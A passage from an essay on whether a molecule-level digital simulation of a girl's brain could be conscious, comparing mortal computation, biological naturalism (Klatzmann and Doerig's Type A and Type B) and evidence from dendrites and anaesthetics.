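Other researchers accept that the brain computes but deny that it computes like a digital computer. Ordinary software is "immortal" because anyone can copy it to a new machine when the old one breaks. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described an alternative, mortal computation, in which each machine would learn to exploit the quirks of its own parts, and what it had learned would be lost when it broke. Alexander Ororbia and Friston developed the idea the following year.

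Seth gives the example of Adrian Thompson, who used simulated evolution in the 1990s to configure reprogrammable chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on how close their components were to the power supply, and others on the temperature of the room. Copying the configuration to another chip wouldn't guarantee the same behaviour.

Immortality takes energy because a digital machine has to keep correcting its 1s and 0s. Seth argues that brains are too efficient to work that way. A human brain uses about 20 watts. If each of the 14,000 processors in the Fudan University simulation used 300 watts, together they would have needed 4.2 million watts, over 200,000 times as much. The brain's efficiency is a good reason to think it isn't a digital computer, but that efficiency has no obvious connection with experience.

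It may still be possible to simulate a mortal computation. Engineers could measure Thompson's chip, including its temperature and power supply, and write a program that predicted what it did. They would then have to decide whether the program performed the chip's computation or only described it. Seth thinks the two computations would be different even if their results matched. A functionalist who cares only about the pattern of causes could reasonably say the difference doesn't matter.

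In *On biological and artificial consciousness*, Milinkovic and Aru start from biology and ask what a cell or a group of neurons can compute. *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) summarizes their answer, which is that the brain's computation mixes continuous changes with discrete events such as spikes, has no clean division between software and hardware, and works within limits set by its energy supply. They call this position biological computationalism.

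We can test all these views against the same imaginary program, which accurately simulates every molecule of the girl's body and brain on a digital computer.

| View | What consciousness needs | Would the program have it? | What else might have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godfrey-Smith | Rhythmic electrical activity in living brains | No, because the computer's own electrical activity has a different pattern | Hardware with similar oscillations, if anyone can build it |
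| Block's hypothesis | Possibly electrochemical mechanisms | No, because no ions or transmitters carry the girl's signals | A device that used different chemicals in the same way |
| Seth | Life | No, because the computer doesn't maintain itself | Artificial life, not necessarily based on carbon |
| Mortal computation, applied to consciousness | A computation tied to its hardware | Only if simulating such a computation counts as performing it | Analogue or brain-like machines |
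| Milinkovic and Aru | The brain's own style of computation | Probably not on a digital computer | A new kind of machine that computes as cells do |

More detail wouldn't change any of the negative answers, because a finer simulation still runs on the same processor. On these views, the way the computer works is a bigger obstacle to the simulated girl being conscious than the material of her brain.

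### When biology would make a testable difference

In a June 2026 paper, Klatzmann and Doerig divide biological naturalism into two types. According to Type A, a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still lack consciousness because it isn't biological. According to Type B, biology matters because it allows some processing that no machine could carry out.

They argue that no experiment could support Type A, for much the same reason as in the unfolding argument against IIT. If surgeons replaced a crucial part of a woman's brain with a chip that did the same processing, she would still pass every test, so no observation could favour the belief that her experience had gone.

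Type B can be tested, but to establish it, its supporters have to find a feature that only living systems can have and show that consciousness changes when the feature does. Klatzmann and Doerig think nobody has yet done both for the same feature. For example, Cao gives reasons to think that some biological functions would be very hard to reproduce, but hasn't shown that consciousness depends on them. Pointing out that every conscious system we know of is alive isn't enough, because they all live on Earth too, and that doesn't show that consciousness requires being on Earth.

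They add that Type B is compatible with computational functionalism, because consciousness might depend entirely on information processing that only living tissue can carry out. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel makes a similar distinction between two "flavors" of biological naturalism. One holds that familiar computers can't achieve some broad functional or behavioural sophistication that consciousness requires. The other would deny consciousness even to a computer that achieved it, and he puts the burden of proof on its supporters. He finds neither entirely compelling.

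If Type B is true, programmers can't build an accurate simulation of the girl's brain, because they will never capture all of its processing. If they can build one, that is evidence against Type B, and only Type A gives a biological reason to deny that the simulated girl feels pain. Biological naturalists who emphasize how complicated neurons are and also say that a perfect simulation would feel nothing are therefore relying on two separate arguments.

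### True but untestable

The best reply to Klatzmann and Doerig is that a claim can be true even if nobody can test it. Julius Caesar either had a headache on a particular morning in 50 BC or he didn't, though we will never find out which. Klatzmann and Doerig concede that Type A could be true in principle and say only that it is "scientifically inert". Anyone deciding whether to switch off the simulated girl would still want to know whether Type A was true.

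The limitation also affects functionalists, because the woman's reports can't show that her experience survived the chip any more than they can show that it disappeared. Functionalists may say that their view is simpler, because it doesn't add a biological requirement that makes no difference to anything we observe. Block considers this simplicity illusory, since a machine might do everything that consciousness does without being conscious.

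In the interview with Carroll, Block describes a possible real case of experiences that differ undetectably. People tell red from green mainly with two types of light-sensitive cell in the eye, each of which normally contains its own pigment. One genetic change puts the first pigment in both types of cell, and another puts the second pigment in both. Either change alone causes colour blindness, but someone with both would have the pigments swapped. Such a man might see ripe tomatoes as other people see grass, but he would have learned to call them red and would behave much like anyone else. Block says one can calculate that such people exist, though whether their colours are really reversed depends on assumptions about the brain's wiring that nobody can test.

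Swapping the pigments also changes which signals travel through the brain, so this isn't an example of Type A. But it shows how science could give us some reason to suspect a difference in experience that ordinary behaviour didn't reveal. A biological naturalist needs comparable reasons to think that experience depends on living cells. Without them, Type A remains possible, but so does the opposite claim that only silicon can be conscious and we are all mistaken about ourselves. We reject the claim about silicon because each of us knows it is false in our own case, but we have no such knowledge about the simulated girl.

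### Dendrites and anaesthetics

There is some evidence that what happens inside a neuron matters to consciousness. Large pyramidal neurons in the cortex receive many signals from other cortical areas at the top of a long dendrite, and other signals closer to the cell body. Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum have argued that consciousness depends on the neuron combining the two. A very simple version of the idea is

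firing rate = b × (1 + g × a),

where b is the input near the cell body, a is the input at the top and g is how well the two ends are connected. If b is 10 and a is 2, a well-connected neuron with g = 1 fires at a rate of 30. With g = 0, it fires at 10, whatever arrives at the top.

In 2020 Suzuki and Larkum tested this connection in mice by using light to activate the tops of the dendrites. The cell bodies fired strongly when the mice were awake, but under each of three anaesthetics the signal largely failed to reach them. Blocking certain receptors in the cortex had the same effect on the dendrites, which gives the finding a chemical explanation.

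This is good evidence that anaesthetics disrupt something more specific than a neuron's general ability to fire. It doesn't prove that this disruption causes unconsciousness, since anaesthetics have many other effects. As Klatzmann and Doerig point out, nobody has shown that a non-biological system couldn't have the relevant features of dendrites. The formula above already captures a crude version of them. The result is therefore a reason to simulate neurons in more detail than the fly models do, but it isn't a reason to think simulation must fail.

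Metabolism may also be involved in anaesthesia. Seth reports the biochemist Nick Lane's proposal that anaesthetics work by disrupting processes in mitochondria that generate strong electromagnetic fields. Some children with inherited mitochondrial defects need unusually small doses of the anaesthetic sevoflurane, which fits the idea that energy supply matters. But synapses need energy to keep transmitting, so the defects may make it easier for the drug to silence them. The children's sensitivity doesn't show that the fields matter, or that metabolism contributes to experience other than through the neurons' signals.

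The gas xenon is an anaesthetic, although it hardly reacts with anything. Na Li and colleagues reported in 2018 that forms of xenon whose nuclei have a quantum property called spin were weaker anaesthetics in mice than forms without it. If other laboratories confirm this, an accurate simulation of anaesthesia might have to include nuclear spin, which most simulations of molecules leave out. Seth warns that even a real quantum effect of this kind could be a peculiarity of our brains rather than a requirement for consciousness in general.

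All of these findings involve changes in how neurons respond, so at most they support Type B. For evidence of Type A, an experimenter would have to alter a volunteer's brain chemistry without changing how any neuron fires, and then learn that the volunteer's experience had changed. But the volunteer could report the change only if some of her neurons fired differently.
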